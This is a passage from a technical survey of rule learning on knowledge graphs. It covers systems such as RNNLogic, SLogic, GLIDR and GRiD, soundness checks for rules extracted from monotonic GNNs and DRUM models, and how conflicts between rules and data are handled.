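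Qu, Chen and colleagues (2020) re-ran both systems in *RNNLogic*. DRUM raised mean reciprocal rank from 0.302 to 0.334 on Kinship, a graph of family terms among speakers of the Australian language Alyawarra, and from 0.483 to 0.548 on the medical graph UMLS. On FB15k-237 it made almost no difference (0.237 to 0.238).

That 0.238 is far below the 0.343 that other comparisons give DRUM, probably because the tests treat ties differently. Rule learners often give many entities the same score, and if no rule applies, every entity scores zero. Some evaluations rank the right answer by counting only the entities with a strictly higher score, so it comes first even when every entity scores zero. Qu and colleagues instead use the average position among the tied entities, which would be 7,271 out of 14,541 on FB15k-237 if every entity tied. In *SLogic*, Le, Tran and colleagues (2025) made the same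 change when testing another rule learner, NCRL, and its score on WN18RR fell from 0.67 to 0.27, so scores for learned rules are comparable only if the tests treat ties the same way.

### A generator and a predictor

A matrix learner has to find the right chains and their weights at the same time, among an exponential number of candidates. RNNLogic gives these jobs to two models. The generator is a recurrent network that takes a relation, such as "uncle", and writes a rule body one relation at a time until it produces a stop signal. The predictor applies a batch of generated rules to the graph and scores each entity e that they reach from the entity h in the question:

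$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_{rule}\;\sum_{path} \psi(rule)\,\phi(path)$$

The inner sum runs over the paths from h to e that follow the rule, ψ is a learned weight for the rule, and φ is a weight for the path. In the simpler version φ is always 1.

In each training round, the program hides a known fact and poses it as a question. The generator proposes rules, and the predictor adjusts their weights to favour the hidden answer. The program then rates each rule by how much it adds to the right answer's score, minus the average amount it adds to the candidates' scores, plus the logarithm of the probability the generator gave it. Suppose the question is uncle(Carl, ?), the answer is Ben, and the candidates are Ben and Paul. The rule "brother, parent" has a weight of 0.6 and reaches only Ben, so its first two terms come to 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The rule "brother, wife" has a weight of 0.2 and reaches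 only Paul, so its first two terms come to 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. If the generator gave both rules the same probability, the first ranks higher. The generator then trains on the best-rated rules as if they were correct examples.

This rating matters because most generated rules never lead to the right answer. When Qu and colleagues trained the generator with ordinary reinforcement learning instead of the loop above, mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.639 to 0.312 on Kinship and from 0.745 to 0.504 on UMLS.

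The rules alone scored 0.288 on FB15k-237 and 0.455 on WN18RR. Weighting each path with entity vectors raised these scores to 0.344 and 0.483, but made the model depend on the entities it was trained on. Qu and colleagues also gave the finished rules to a stronger neural predictor. With 200 rules per relation and no entity vectors, this predictor scored 0.489 on WN18RR, compared with 0.476 for the embedding model RotatE.

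### Weights that depend on the question

In all these systems, a rule has the same weight for every question about its relation. Le and colleagues give two rules for predicting where a person lives, one based on birthplace and the other on workplace. The birthplace rule may hold more often overall, but the workplace rule is much better for the head of a large company.

The SLogic system first collects all path rules up to a fixed length and ranks them by a cautious estimate of confidence, the lower end of a 95% interval. A rule that is right for 40 of 50 pairs gets 0.67, while one that is right for 4 of 5 gets only 0.38, though both have a confidence of 0.8. For each question, an R-GCN encodes the surroundings of the question's entity as a vector, a recurrent network encodes each rule as a vector, and a small network scores how well they match. SLogic is trained to rank rules that reach the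 right answer above high-confidence rules that lead to other entities.

SLogic's scores can reverse the ranking of rules by general confidence. For example, one rule for "is located in" goes through an event that a place took part in, and another goes through a capital city. The capital rule has the higher general confidence (0.96 against 0.85). SLogic scored the event rule higher for the film *Old Shatterhand* (−0.35 against −2.48) and the capital rule higher for the University of Alaska (0.02 against −1.64). The rule with the higher score was correct both times.

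SLogic's mean reciprocal rank was higher than that of a version that used only the general ranking, by 32% on WN18RR, 34% on YAGO3-10 and 18% on FB15k-237. The gain was smallest on FB15k-237, where more than half the candidate rules were already nearly certain. Scores in the table rank tied entities at their average position. A dash means the method could not run on the machine.

| Method | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
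|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 0.24 | 0.38 | – |
| DRUM | 0.23 | 0.38 | – |
| RNNLogic, rules only | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| SLogic | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| RotatE (embeddings) | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

NBFNet, which does not produce a list of rules, scored higher than all of these on the first two graphs.

*QORH* (Xu, 2026) also combines mined path rules with a GNN, but for graphs whose relations did not occur in training. Earlier systems of this kind link two relations if one can follow the other. This loses information, because a graph may contain the pairs "brother, parent" and "parent, employer" without the whole chain "brother, parent, employer". QORH represents each complete rule as one edge that joins all its relations in order, and a small network selects rules based on their confidence and coverage. Xu reports better results than earlier methods with new entities and with new relations.

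### Rules that are not chains

A path rule follows one trail from x to z, so it cannot require two separate connections between them. For example, a rule for full siblings must check that x and z share two different parents, but the path rule "x's parent is z's parent" also matches half-siblings. A richer rule may add conditions on the middle entities or join several paths. AMIE can already find such rules, but there are many more of them than path rules. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates that allowing a body of L conditions to take any shape multiplies the number of candidates by about L to the power L, which is 27 for three conditions.

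*GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) learns such rules with gradients. It fixes the number of variables and gives each pair of variables a slot that can hold one condition, so four variables have six slots. Each slot has a weight for every relation, every reversed relation and "no condition".

To test a pair of entities, GLIDR keeps a list of the entities each variable could stand for and shrinks the lists by passing messages through the slots. For the uncle rule and the pair (Carl, Ben), x is Carl, z is Ben, and y could at first be anyone. The message from Carl through "brother" allows only Ann, and the message from Ben through "parent" allows Ann and Paul. Taking the smaller of each entity's two values leaves only Ann. The rule fails if any list becomes empty, so the score is the smallest of the lists' highest values.

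This procedure is exact for chains and trees. It can also represent the conflict-of-interest rule that NBFNet cannot, in which the same student must write a paper and sit on a committee. Because GLIDR fixes both ends of the pair, its list of possible students keeps only those who meet both conditions. It can give false matches for other rules with cycles. If a rule requires three entities linked in a triangle and nothing else narrows down the choice, GLIDR also accepts a ring of six, since every entity in the ring has suitable neighbours.

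GLIDR is slow because it must test every candidate answer separately. Ranking the answers for the FB15k-237 test set took about 40 hours on four A100 graphics processors. Its mean reciprocal rank there was 0.20, below the 0.24 that Neural LP scored with much simpler rules. GLIDR did better on the small graphs, scoring 0.72 on Kinship against 0.64 for RNNLogic's rules, though DRUM beat it on Family (0.95 against 0.90). At least one of GLIDR's Family figures must be wrong, because Johnson and colleagues also report that it ranked 93.2% of the correct answers first, which would put its mean reciprocal rank above 0.90.

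### What is lost when weights become rules

A trained GLIDR is still a set of mixtures, not a set of rules. To get rules, Johnson and colleagues take the relations with the highest weights in each slot, until these cover 25% of the total weight. If several relations are needed, they join them with "or". Mean reciprocal rank fell on all three graphs:

| Graph | Trained weights | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
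| Family | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Kinship | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| UMLS | 0.81 | 0.67 |

One extracted rule shows how this happens:

niece(x, y) ∧ (aunt(z, x) ∨ uncle(z, x)) ∧ brother(z, y) → niece(x, z)

The condition "aunt or uncle" is correct for both sexes, but brother(z, y) requires z to be a man, so the rule never finds an aunt's niece. The learned weights fell between a rule for aunts and a rule for uncles, and the extracted rule mixes the two.

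Neural LP and DRUM also add up the scores of all the paths to an entity, so an entity with five weak paths can outscore one with a single strong path. No individual rule explains that ranking. A list of extracted rules may therefore misrepresent how the model made its predictions, and needs checking.

### Generating whole rule bodies

Cheng and colleagues avoid extraction by generating discrete rules from the start. Their system, GRiD, writes a rule body as a square table with a row and a column for each variable. Each cell holds a relation or is empty. During training, a diffusion process replaces random cells with random relations until the rule is unrecognizable, and a graph transformer learns to restore it step by step. The training examples come from random walks in the graph, with extra branches or cycles added. To make rules for "uncle", GRiD starts from a random table and turns it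 into a rule step by step, using that relation as a guide.

Restoring examples teaches the network which rules are common, not which are good. A second phase therefore uses reinforcement learning, with this reward for each finished rule:

$$R = \sqrt[3]{\text{coverage}\times\text{confidence}\times\text{PCA confidence}}$$

Coverage is the share of known facts that the rule accounts for, and PCA confidence is confidence under the partial completeness assumption. If the graph has 100 known uncle facts and the uncle rule accounts for 40 of them, the rule gets the cube root of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.91, or 0.66. A rule that is always right but covers only one of the 100 gets 0.22. With a plain average, the two rules would get 0.70 and 0.67, so the list would fill with rules that cover few facts. In tests on YAGO3-10, the cube root did better than a sum, and the second phase as a whole improved every score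 by about 10%.

Rules of other shapes help most as a supplement to chains. With the same total number of rules, mean reciprocal rank was:

| Graph | Chains only | Other shapes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.948 | 0.906 | 0.953 |
| WN18RR | 0.387 | 0.316 | 0.451 |

Each added condition requires another fact that may be missing from the graph, so the richer rules reach fewer answers. The best mixtures gave these rules only 10% to 20% of the weight. They beat chains for about 21% of the relations in FB15k-237 and for none in Family, where chains already express nearly everything.

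Averaged over five runs, GRiD scored 0.423 on FB15k-237, 0.438 on WN18RR and 0.549 on YAGO3-10. These scores can't be compared with the others in this section, because Cheng and colleagues made their own random test sets and ranked tied entities in the most favourable way.

### Rules drafted by language models

A language model already knows what an uncle is, so it could propose rules without any search. ChatRule does this by prompting a language model for rules and checking them against the graph. Cheng and colleagues include it in their comparison:

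| Method | Family | UMLS | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatRule | 0.906 | 0.775 | 0.325 |
| AnyBURL | 0.940 | 0.688 | 0.659 |
| GRiD | 0.953 | 0.835 | 0.672 |

ChatRule beat AnyBURL on UMLS, whose relations have familiar medical meanings, but did about half as well on Kinship. This is probably because the language model can't interpret the Alyawarra kinship terms well. The evidence is one comparison on three small graphs, but it suggests using a language model to propose rules where relation names are informative, and using counts from the graph to choose which to keep.

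### Replacing the GNN with rules

*Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SymGraph, a system that classifies whole graphs without a neural network. SymGraph assigns a code to the shape of each node's neighbourhood, up to a fixed distance. It then groups the nodes that play the same structural role in that neighbourhood and records the features of each group. A decision tree turns these features into conditions such as "more than one carbon in this position". A predicate combines a shape with one set of conditions. SymGraph counts how often each predicate occurs in the graph, and a second decision tree predicts the label from the counts.

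This separates some graphs that message passing confuses. In bicyclopentyl, the two-step neighbourhood of an atom that is not next to a junction is a closed ring of five atoms, while in decalin it is an open chain of five. However, SymGraph's shape code comes from colour refinement, so different neighbourhoods that colour refinement cannot separate may still get the same code.

Geng and colleagues report that SymGraph was more accurate than self-explaining GNNs and trained 10 to 100 times faster, using only a CPU. However, a neighbourhood shape that never occurred in training matches no predicate, so larger neighbourhoods make the rules more exact but less likely to apply to a new graph. The more accurate version also replaces the second decision tree with a random forest, which has too many trees for a person to read as one set of rules.

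### Learning from wrong labels

*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) presents a rule learner designed to handle uncertain facts and wrong labels. For every possible condition, it learns whether to include the condition, include its negation or leave it out. A condition that is left out gets the value 1, so it doesn't affect the "and". Many differentiable learners compute "and" by multiplying, so ten conditions that are each 0.9 true give only 0.35, and the training signal fades. ANDRE uses a weighted average that gives almost all the weight to the lowest value, so the same ten conditions give 0.9. Replacing this average with multiplication lowered accuracy from 0.92 to 0.76.

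Sharifi and colleagues tested it with noise by generating examples from known rules and flipping some of the labels. They compared it with DFORL, another differentiable rule learner.

| Alternatives in the true rule | Examples | Labels flipped | DFORL | ANDRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10–30% | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 500 | 5–45% | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5–25% | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Each score is an average over the noise levels. Across all noise levels, ANDRE recovered 9 of the 14 true rules. The test data were tables of truth values, not graphs. To use ANDRE on a knowledge graph, a program must first turn the graph into such a table, with a column for every possible condition, which limits ANDRE to small graphs or short rules.

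Johnson and colleagues added noise to real graphs by giving randomly chosen training facts the wrong relation. GLIDR's accuracy fell only slightly until about half the facts were wrong. Ordinary rule mining should also tolerate random errors, although none of these tests measured this. If 20% of uncle facts carry the wrong relation, the uncle rule's confidence drops from 0.8 to about 0.64, and other rules for "uncle" drop in proportion, so the ranking barely changes. Systematic errors are more dangerous because rule mining can learn their pattern as a rule.

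### Choosing a learner

RNNLogic is a good first choice for a small graph, with up to a few thousand entities, where accuracy matters more than speed. Without entity vectors, it matched RotatE on UMLS and nearly matched it on Kinship, and it did better relative to RotatE as Qu and colleagues removed training facts. GLIDR is worth the extra computation if the relations depend on several conditions at once.

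On a large graph, the choice of method depends first on whether it will run. DRUM ran out of memory on YAGO3-10, which has 123,182 entities. On the same graph, RNNLogic took 578 minutes and SLogic took 114, or 36 with a setting that lowered its score by about 3%. AnyBURL is a good first choice because it gives usable rules whenever the user stops it. If one fixed ranking of the rules is too coarse, SLogic can then add weights that depend on the question.

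Differentiable learners have the strongest evidence of coping with noisy labels, but only on small problems. For a large noisy graph, it is safer to mine rules and require a minimum support, or to rank them by SLogic's cautious confidence score, since a few random errors rarely produce the same pattern many times.

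## Checking which rules a trained network follows

The rules extracted from a rule learner can misrepresent the model, and an ordinary GNN does not provide any. Test accuracy does not show whether a network follows a particular rule, because the network may predict correctly on the test graphs and still break the rule on others. For some networks, a short calculation can show whether the network follows the rule on every possible graph.

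### Sound and complete rules

A network turns one set of facts into another, as a Datalog program does. Write T_N(D) for the facts that a network N predicts from the facts D, and T_r(D) for the conclusions that a rule r draws from D in one round. The rule is *sound* for the network if

$$T_r(D) \subseteq T_N(D) \quad \text{for every } D$$

so the network predicts everything the rule concludes, on any input. A set of rules is *complete* for the network if the opposite holds, so the rules account for every prediction. Rules that are both sound and complete are *faithful*, and they can stand in for the network on any graph.

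A rule is sound for a network if the network predicts every conclusion of the rule on every graph, so one missed conclusion on one graph makes the rule unsound. A sound rule can still be false in the real world. For example, "everyone is everyone's uncle" is sound for a network that predicts "uncle" for every pair.

### Testing a rule on its own body

Take the rule brother(x, y) ∧ isParent(y) → isUncle(x) and a one-layer network that predicts a fact when its number is at least 1. The network adds 1.2 to a man's "uncle" number for each person who is a parent and whose brother he is. The test has four steps:

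1. Replace the variables with entities, such as Carl for x and Ann for y.
2. Build a graph that contains only the rule's body: brother(Carl, Ann) and isParent(Ann).
3. Run the network on this graph.
4. Check whether it predicts the head, isUncle(Carl).

Carl's number is 1.2, so the network passes. For any network, failing this test shows that the rule is unsound, because the small graph is then a counterexample.

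Passing the test does not prove that the rule is sound for the network. Suppose the network also adds −0.5 for each friend. Carl has no friends in the test graph, so his number there is still 1.2 and the network passes. Adding the fact friend(Carl, Dora) lowers his number to 0.7, and the network no longer makes the prediction, so the rule is not sound for it.

If the network is monotonic, which non-negative weights help to ensure, adding facts to a graph can never lower the network's output. Every graph in which the rule applies to some man contains a copy of the test graph around him, so his number is at least the 1.2 computed on the test graph. One run on the test graph therefore checks the rule for infinitely many graphs.

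Two variables can also stand for the same entity. Suppose the weight is 0.6 and the rule requires x to be the brother of y and y′, who are both parents. The test graph with two different people as y and y′ gives 1.2. But unless the rule says that y and y′ differ, it also applies to a man with only one such sibling, for whom the network computes 0.6. A network that sums its messages must therefore pass the test for every way of merging the variables. For three variables there are five ways: all different, all the same, or any one of the three pairs merged. A network that takes the maximum needs only the test with all variables different, because merging neighbours cannot lower a maximum.

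### Networks that match a Datalog program

*Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, by Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, introduces the test and a family of networks designed for it, called monotonic GNNs. Their weights are never negative, each layer takes the maximum over a node's neighbours, and the activation and threshold functions never decrease as their input grows. The bias, a fixed number added at every node, may be negative because it does not depend on the graph. A bias of −1 lets a node require both of two conditions. If each condition contributes 1, the total reaches the threshold of 1 only when both hold.

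Each monotonic GNN provably predicts the same facts as one round of applying some Datalog program. The conditions in the program's rules branch out from the entities in the head like a tree, so no rule can require a triangle. The number of layers and the length of the vectors limit the size of the rules, so there are finitely many candidates. In principle, an algorithm can test each candidate and keep the sound ones. That takes too long for most networks, so in practice people extract only some of the rules. Skipping redundant candidates saves time. For example, if "A implies B" is sound, then "A and C imply B" must be sound too.

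In their later work on max and sum networks, Tena Cucala and colleagues showed that rules can also match a network that sums its messages, even though the sum can grow without limit and a rule has a fixed number of variables. Suppose the threshold is 1 and every neighbour that contributes adds at least 0.3. Four such neighbours are enough to pass the threshold and a fifth changes nothing, so the equivalent rules never need to count beyond "at least four different neighbours". They prove this by working back through the layers and finding a limit for each one.

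The original monotonic GNNs predict relations using an encoding that adds a node for each pair of entities that occur together in a recorded fact. The network can therefore predict a new relation only between two entities that already share a fact. For example, it could not derive uncle(Carl, Ben) from the original family graph, because no fact there mentions both Carl and Ben.

### Why rules read off Neural LP and DRUM were unfaithful

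Neural LP and DRUM learn weights for chains of relations, and people extract a rule by multiplying the weights along a chain. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022) argued in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* that developers often claimed without justification that these rules approximate or explain the model.

Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, give an example with a small DRUM model that predicts diagnoses. It puts a weight of 1 on "contact" at the first step and 1 on "diagnose" at the second, and it predicts a fact if the score is above 1.5. The extracted rule is

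contact(x, z) ∧ diagnose(z, y) → diagnose(x, y)

with a strength of 1 × 1 = 1. This looks like a rule that anyone who has met a flu patient has flu. But the model adds up the scores of all paths, so Alice gets 1 for one contact with flu and 2 for two. It diagnoses her only if she has met at least two flu patients, and the extracted rule is unsound.

Different rules can also combine. Suppose one path through Alice's contacts and another through her symptoms each score 0.8. Neither reaches the threshold of 1.5 alone, but together they score 1.6. The model then follows a rule that requires both paths, which no single chain can express.

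Wang and colleagues proved that the extracted rules are sound if one keeps only those whose strength is above the model's threshold. In the flu example this removes the only rule, so nothing is left to explain the diagnoses. They also proved that some DRUM models have no faithful Datalog program at all, because ordinary Datalog cannot count. Allowing inequalities solves this. The flu model becomes the rule

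contact(x, z) ∧ diagnose(z, y) ∧ contact(x, z′) ∧ diagnose(z′, y) ∧ z ≠ z′ → diagnose(x, y)

Their algorithm finds a faithful set of such rules for any DRUM model, but it must consider every combination of chains and counts, which can take a very long time. They offer two faster options. One extracts sound rules that cover all the model's predictions on one particular graph. The other restricts the model to make extraction easier, which reduces what the model can express.

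More flexible learners have the same difficulty. Johnson and colleagues tried several ways of extracting rules from GLIDR and found that no single method worked best for every rule.

### Proving that a network has no sound rules

Ordinary R-GCNs have negative weights, so passing the body-only test does not prove that they follow a rule. Morris and colleagues looked for a way to show which of these networks' predictions still behave monotonically. They examined each slot of the final vector, which has one slot for each predicate the network can output.

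Some slots can never decrease when facts are added, even if the network has negative weights elsewhere, and the test is still valid for these. At the other extreme are *unbounded* slots, whose values can be made arbitrarily low by adding facts. The "uncle" slot in the example with friends is unbounded. If a rule requires Carl to have five siblings who are parents, its body gives him 5 × 1.2 = 6, but adding eleven friends lowers this to 0.5. Enough friends will outweigh any number of conditions in a rule, so no rule that concludes isUncle is sound.

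In a network with several layers, the extra nodes may influence Carl through a chain of relations. To check whether a slot is unbounded, a program picks a set of node labels and a relation for each layer, then multiplies through the network's message matrices, setting negative numbers to zero between layers. If the final value for the slot is negative, the slot is unbounded. There are usually too many combinations to try them all, so Morris and colleagues sampled 1,000 at random. Sampling can miss an unbounded slot, but it never wrongly labels a slot as unbounded.

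### What Morris and colleagues found

To know which rules a network ought to learn, they used LogInfer, a framework that plants rules in a dataset. It takes an existing graph, applies chosen rules and adds the conclusions as new facts. Morris and colleagues applied it to FB15k-237 and WN18RR with these patterns:

- *Hierarchy*: R(x, y) → S(x, y)
- *Symmetry*: R(x, y) → R(y, x)
- *Cup*: R(x, y) ∧ S(y, z) ∧ T(w, x) → P(x, y)
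- *Hierarchy with exceptions*: R(x, y) → T(x, y), unless y has an S relation to something

A "super-hierarchy" version added many more conclusions of the hierarchy rules to make those rules as easy to learn as possible. During training, 10% of the facts served as targets and the rest as input. The negative examples were facts with the correct relation replaced by a wrong one.

The table gives averages over ten runs for two sets of two-layer R-GCNs, one trained in the usual way and one with every negative weight reset to zero after each training step. "Sound" is the share of planted rules that are sound for the network.

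| Dataset | Usual training: accuracy | Sound | No negative weights: accuracy | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, hierarchy | 98.87% | 0% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WN18RR, symmetry | 98.95% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| WN18RR, super-hierarchy | 99.66% | 0% | 99.67% | 98% |
| FB15k-237, hierarchy | 92.21% | 0% | 97.47% | 54% |
| FB15k-237, symmetry | 94.03% | 0% | 98.11% | 91% |
| FB15k-237, super-hierarchy | 98.87% | 0% | 99.67% | 52% |

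With the usual training, every output slot was unbounded in every experiment, so these networks provably had no sound rules. On the WN18RR super-hierarchy data, two networks with almost identical accuracy differed completely in whether they followed the planted rules. Even without negative weights, accuracy was a poor guide to whether a network followed the rules. On the FB15k-237 super-hierarchy data, the network got 99.67% of the answers right, but almost half the planted rules failed on some grounding.

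The restricted networks nearly always did better on the test data, although the standard networks always fitted the training data more closely. The planted rules are monotonic, so a network that can only learn monotonic patterns has an advantage.

That advantage disappears when rules have exceptions. Morris and colleagues made datasets that mix ordinary planted rules with rules of the fourth kind. They also tried a compromise that sets the smallest weights to zero after each pass through the training data, until more than a chosen share of the output slots are monotonic. The results for WN18RR with both kinds of hierarchy were:

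| Training | Accuracy | Exception-free planted rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% of slots monotonic | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% |

If a network without negative weights predicts T(x, y) from R(x, y), it will still predict T(x, y) after y gains an S relation, even when the rule makes that an exception. The negative examples included such cases, so the network lost accuracy whether it learned the rule without the exception or ignored the rule. On the mixture with cup rules, it found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of its positive predictions were correct, which suggests that it learned the rules without their exceptions.

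These results show that nobody can rely on a normally trained R-GCN to follow a rule on every graph, but not that it often breaks the rule on realistic graphs. A counterexample may need many oddly connected nodes, and the networks answered nearly all the test questions correctly. Morris and colleagues list looser definitions of soundness as future work. Their analysis also fixes the scaling constant at 1 and uses the encoding with pair nodes, whereas the original R-GCN usually divides by the number of neighbours and scores pairs with DistMult. Two papers from 2025 address these differences.

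### Adding a scoring function

A scoring function can predict a relation between any two entities, including pairs that share no fact. In *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) asked which scoring functions preserve monotonicity. DistMult does if its learned numbers are non-negative, because it only multiplies and adds. The same holds for RESCAL, which multiplies the two vectors through a full matrix for each relation. TransE never does, because it measures the distance between two vectors, and raising a number in one of them can increase the distance and lower the score. RotatE and ComplEx don't either, because they also involve subtraction.

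The scoring function can force extra rules on the network. DistMult ignores the order of the two entities, so if the uncle rule is sound, the rule that draws the reversed conclusion is sound as well. The network's layers impose a further limit. For a monotonic network that takes maximums, a chain rule can be sound only if the network also has a simpler sound rule that implies it, with separate conditions on the two ends. For the uncle rule, this could be

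brother(x, y) ∧ parent(y′, z) → uncle(x, z)

which makes every man with a sibling the uncle of everyone with a parent. This is the failure that marking the source entity avoids, and here it appears as a rule that a person can read.

The table shows the accuracy of networks that take maximums, with RESCAL as the scoring function. The last three datasets are standard inductive tests with new entities.

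| Dataset | No restriction | No negative weights | Planted rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, hierarchy | 92.7% | 88.6% | 60% |
| WN18RR, symmetry | 96.1% | 94.3% | 92% |
| WN18RR, cup and exceptions | 78.0% | 73.2% | 40% |
| WN18RR, version 1 | 91.5% | 95.8% | – |
| FB15k-237, version 1 | 58.8% | 91.0% | – |
| NELL, version 1 | 58.9% | 70.6% | – |

The restriction lowered accuracy by a few points on the planted data and raised it on the standard tests. The 32-point gain on FB15k-237 is less impressive than it looks, because the unrestricted network's threshold was far too low for the test data. That network found 96.5% of the true facts, but only 55% of its positive predictions were correct. On the validation data used to set the threshold, it separated true facts from false ones much better than the restricted network did (0.96 against 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect).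 Morris and colleagues suspect overfitting. The accuracy figures therefore depend on both the quality of the scores and how well the threshold carried over to the test data.

Every rule is sound for a network that predicts every fact, so a large number of sound rules is not a good sign in itself. With one neural scoring function on NELL, 176,836 of the 186,592 possible rules with two conditions were sound. That network predicted nearly everything, so it found every true fact, but only 52% of its positive predictions were correct.

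### Averages instead of sums

In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) studied networks that average their messages, as the original R-GCN usually does. They kept all weights non-negative, so only the averaging could make a network non-monotonic.

When a network averages over neighbours, each neighbour without the relevant label weakens the evidence from those that have it. With a weight of 1.2, a man whose only sibling is a parent gets a score of 1.2. If he has a second sibling who is not a parent, his score is 0.6, and it approaches zero as the number of childless siblings grows. The rule brother(x, y) ∧ isParent(y) → isUncle(x) can therefore be sound only if the shorter rule brother(x, y) → isUncle(x) is already sound. More generally, Morris and Horrocks proved that, within a broad class of monotonic rules, every sound rule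 follows from sound rules whose conditions concern only the entity's own labels and the types of edge it has. To check each such rule, it is enough to run the network once on a graph with the entity and a single unlabelled neighbour.

With pair nodes predicting relations, the only rules left were those in which every condition is about the same two entities in the same order, which excludes symmetry. On the WN18RR data with planted symmetry rules, the averaging network reached 100% accuracy but had an average of 0.4 sound rules over five runs. A sum network without negative weights had made every planted rule sound on this kind of data.

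They also showed how to explain any single prediction with a sound rule. The rule describes the entity's surroundings as far as the network's layers reach, and it limits the number of neighbours, as in "has two advisers and no others", to prevent dilution by extra neighbours. These rules are long, averaging 25 conditions on LUBM, an artificial dataset about universities. The simple rules were enough for all but 22 of the 1,990 correct predictions there.

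Some of the simple rules were clearly wrong. On average, two rules on LUBM and 29 on a version of FB15k-237 had empty bodies, meaning that their conclusions applied to everything. One LUBM network had learned that everything is a publication. Publications in LUBM have no incoming edges, so their nodes receive no messages. Without negative weights, messages can only raise a node's score, so a network that labels a node with no messages as a publication must label every node as one. The restricted networks still reached 91.5% accuracy on this dataset. Another network had correctly learned that research assistants are graduate students, but had also wrongly learned that all graduate students are research assistants.

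Listing the sound rules exposed these errors, but the number of simple rules grows exponentially with the number of predicates. So for the FB15k-237 data, Morris and Horrocks checked only rules with at most one condition.

### Explanations judged by agreement on data

Most methods for explaining GNNs produce an explanation after training and measure its *fidelity*, which is how well it agrees with the network on a set of graphs. They don't prove that the explanation is correct. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build logical rules from patterns that follow the network's message passing. They argue that earlier rule-based methods measured fidelity on internal concepts that users never see, so an explanation could score well and still match the actual graphs badly. When they measured fidelity on the graphs themselves, LogicXGNN improved on earlier methods by over 20% on average,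 and it ran 10 to 100 times faster.

*EDGE* (Sapkota, Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) compares methods that give logical rules as explanations with methods that pick out the part of the graph behind a prediction. The logical methods did well at explaining complex, structured data, but the others agreed more closely with the GNN.

A rule can have high fidelity on a dataset and still be unsound. In the example with friends, suppose nobody in the test graphs has a recorded friend. The uncle rule then matches the network's predictions for every person, but it stops matching them as soon as someone adds friendships to the graph. A soundness proof rules out this kind of failure.

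Fidelity can be measured for any trained GNN, including one with negative weights that has no sound rules to find. It also reflects the predictions that the rules miss, whereas a short list of sound rules may explain only a few of the network's predictions. A method like LogicXGNN is the practical choice for finding out roughly what an existing network does. If a rule must hold on future graphs, it is better to train a monotonic network and test the rule, provided the task has few exceptions. If the outputs only need to obey a rule, a layer that guarantees valid outputs is simpler than either approach.

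## When rules conflict with the data or are met for the wrong reason

Networks without negative weights lost accuracy when Morris and colleagues planted rules with exceptions. Real rules nearly always have exceptions and real graphs contain errors, so it is worth measuring how much a rule and a graph disagree before training on both.

### Counting violations before training

A rule's satisfaction rate should count only groundings whose body is true. In the graph of Carl, Ann and Ben, the uncle rule has 27 groundings, and the graph does not record uncle(Carl, Ben). If missing facts are treated as false, the one grounding whose body is true is violated, and the other 26 hold because their bodies are false. Counting all 27 gives 96% satisfaction, even though the rule failed in the only case where it applied.

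A rule violation can come from a missing fact, a wrong record, a true exception or a bad rule. Checking a sample of the violations against another source can show whether facts are missing. If that source confirms most of the rule's conclusions, the rule is filling gaps as intended.

Wrong records tend to break several rules at once. *Logical Grammar Induction via Graph Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a clinical data system that uses rules such as Pregnancy(x) → Female(x) and PediatricWard(x) → Age(x) < 18 to find faulty records and calculate corrections. A patient recorded as male and pregnant has at least one wrong entry, though the rule does not show which. But a 19-year-old on a children's ward breaks the second rule without any error, and an automatic correction would replace a true age with a false one. *Π-NeSy* (Baaj and Marquis, 2025) describes a graded check that finds the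 smallest change that would make a training example agree with the rules. Examples that need a large change are worth inspecting first.

True exceptions to a rule usually have something in common, and a small decision tree trained to predict which groundings fail can identify it. For example, if most failures of "papers that cite each other share a topic" involve papers about software tools, the rule needs a condition that excludes those papers.

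With six equally common topics, two random papers share a topic about 17% of the time, so the rule that linked papers share a topic carries almost no information if it holds for only 20% of linked pairs. Werner and colleagues calculate separately for each topic how often the rule holds, which matters because a rule may hold for one topic and fail for another.

### What each kind of model does with a conflict

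A hard rule forces errors when the data violate it. If the citation rule is hard, all papers joined by a chain of citations must get the same topic. In a connected group of six AI papers and four database papers, the most accurate output the rule allows labels all ten as AI and gets four wrong.

Some systems use rules written by a language model, and those rules can be wrong. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) tests one such system, NeuPSL, on logic puzzles. NeuPSL applies the rules consistently whether or not they are accurate. It still did 15% better than the language model alone, so consistent reasoning can help even when the rules are imperfect.

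A fixed weight in the loss trades accuracy for compliance. Take a group of pairs for which the rule's body is a recorded fact, and suppose the head is true for a share p of them. If the network cannot tell the pairs apart, it gives them all the same probability b. With a penalty of −log b for breaking the rule, the average loss and the b that minimizes it are

$$-p\log b-(1-p)\log(1-b)-\lambda\log b, \qquad b=\frac{p+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

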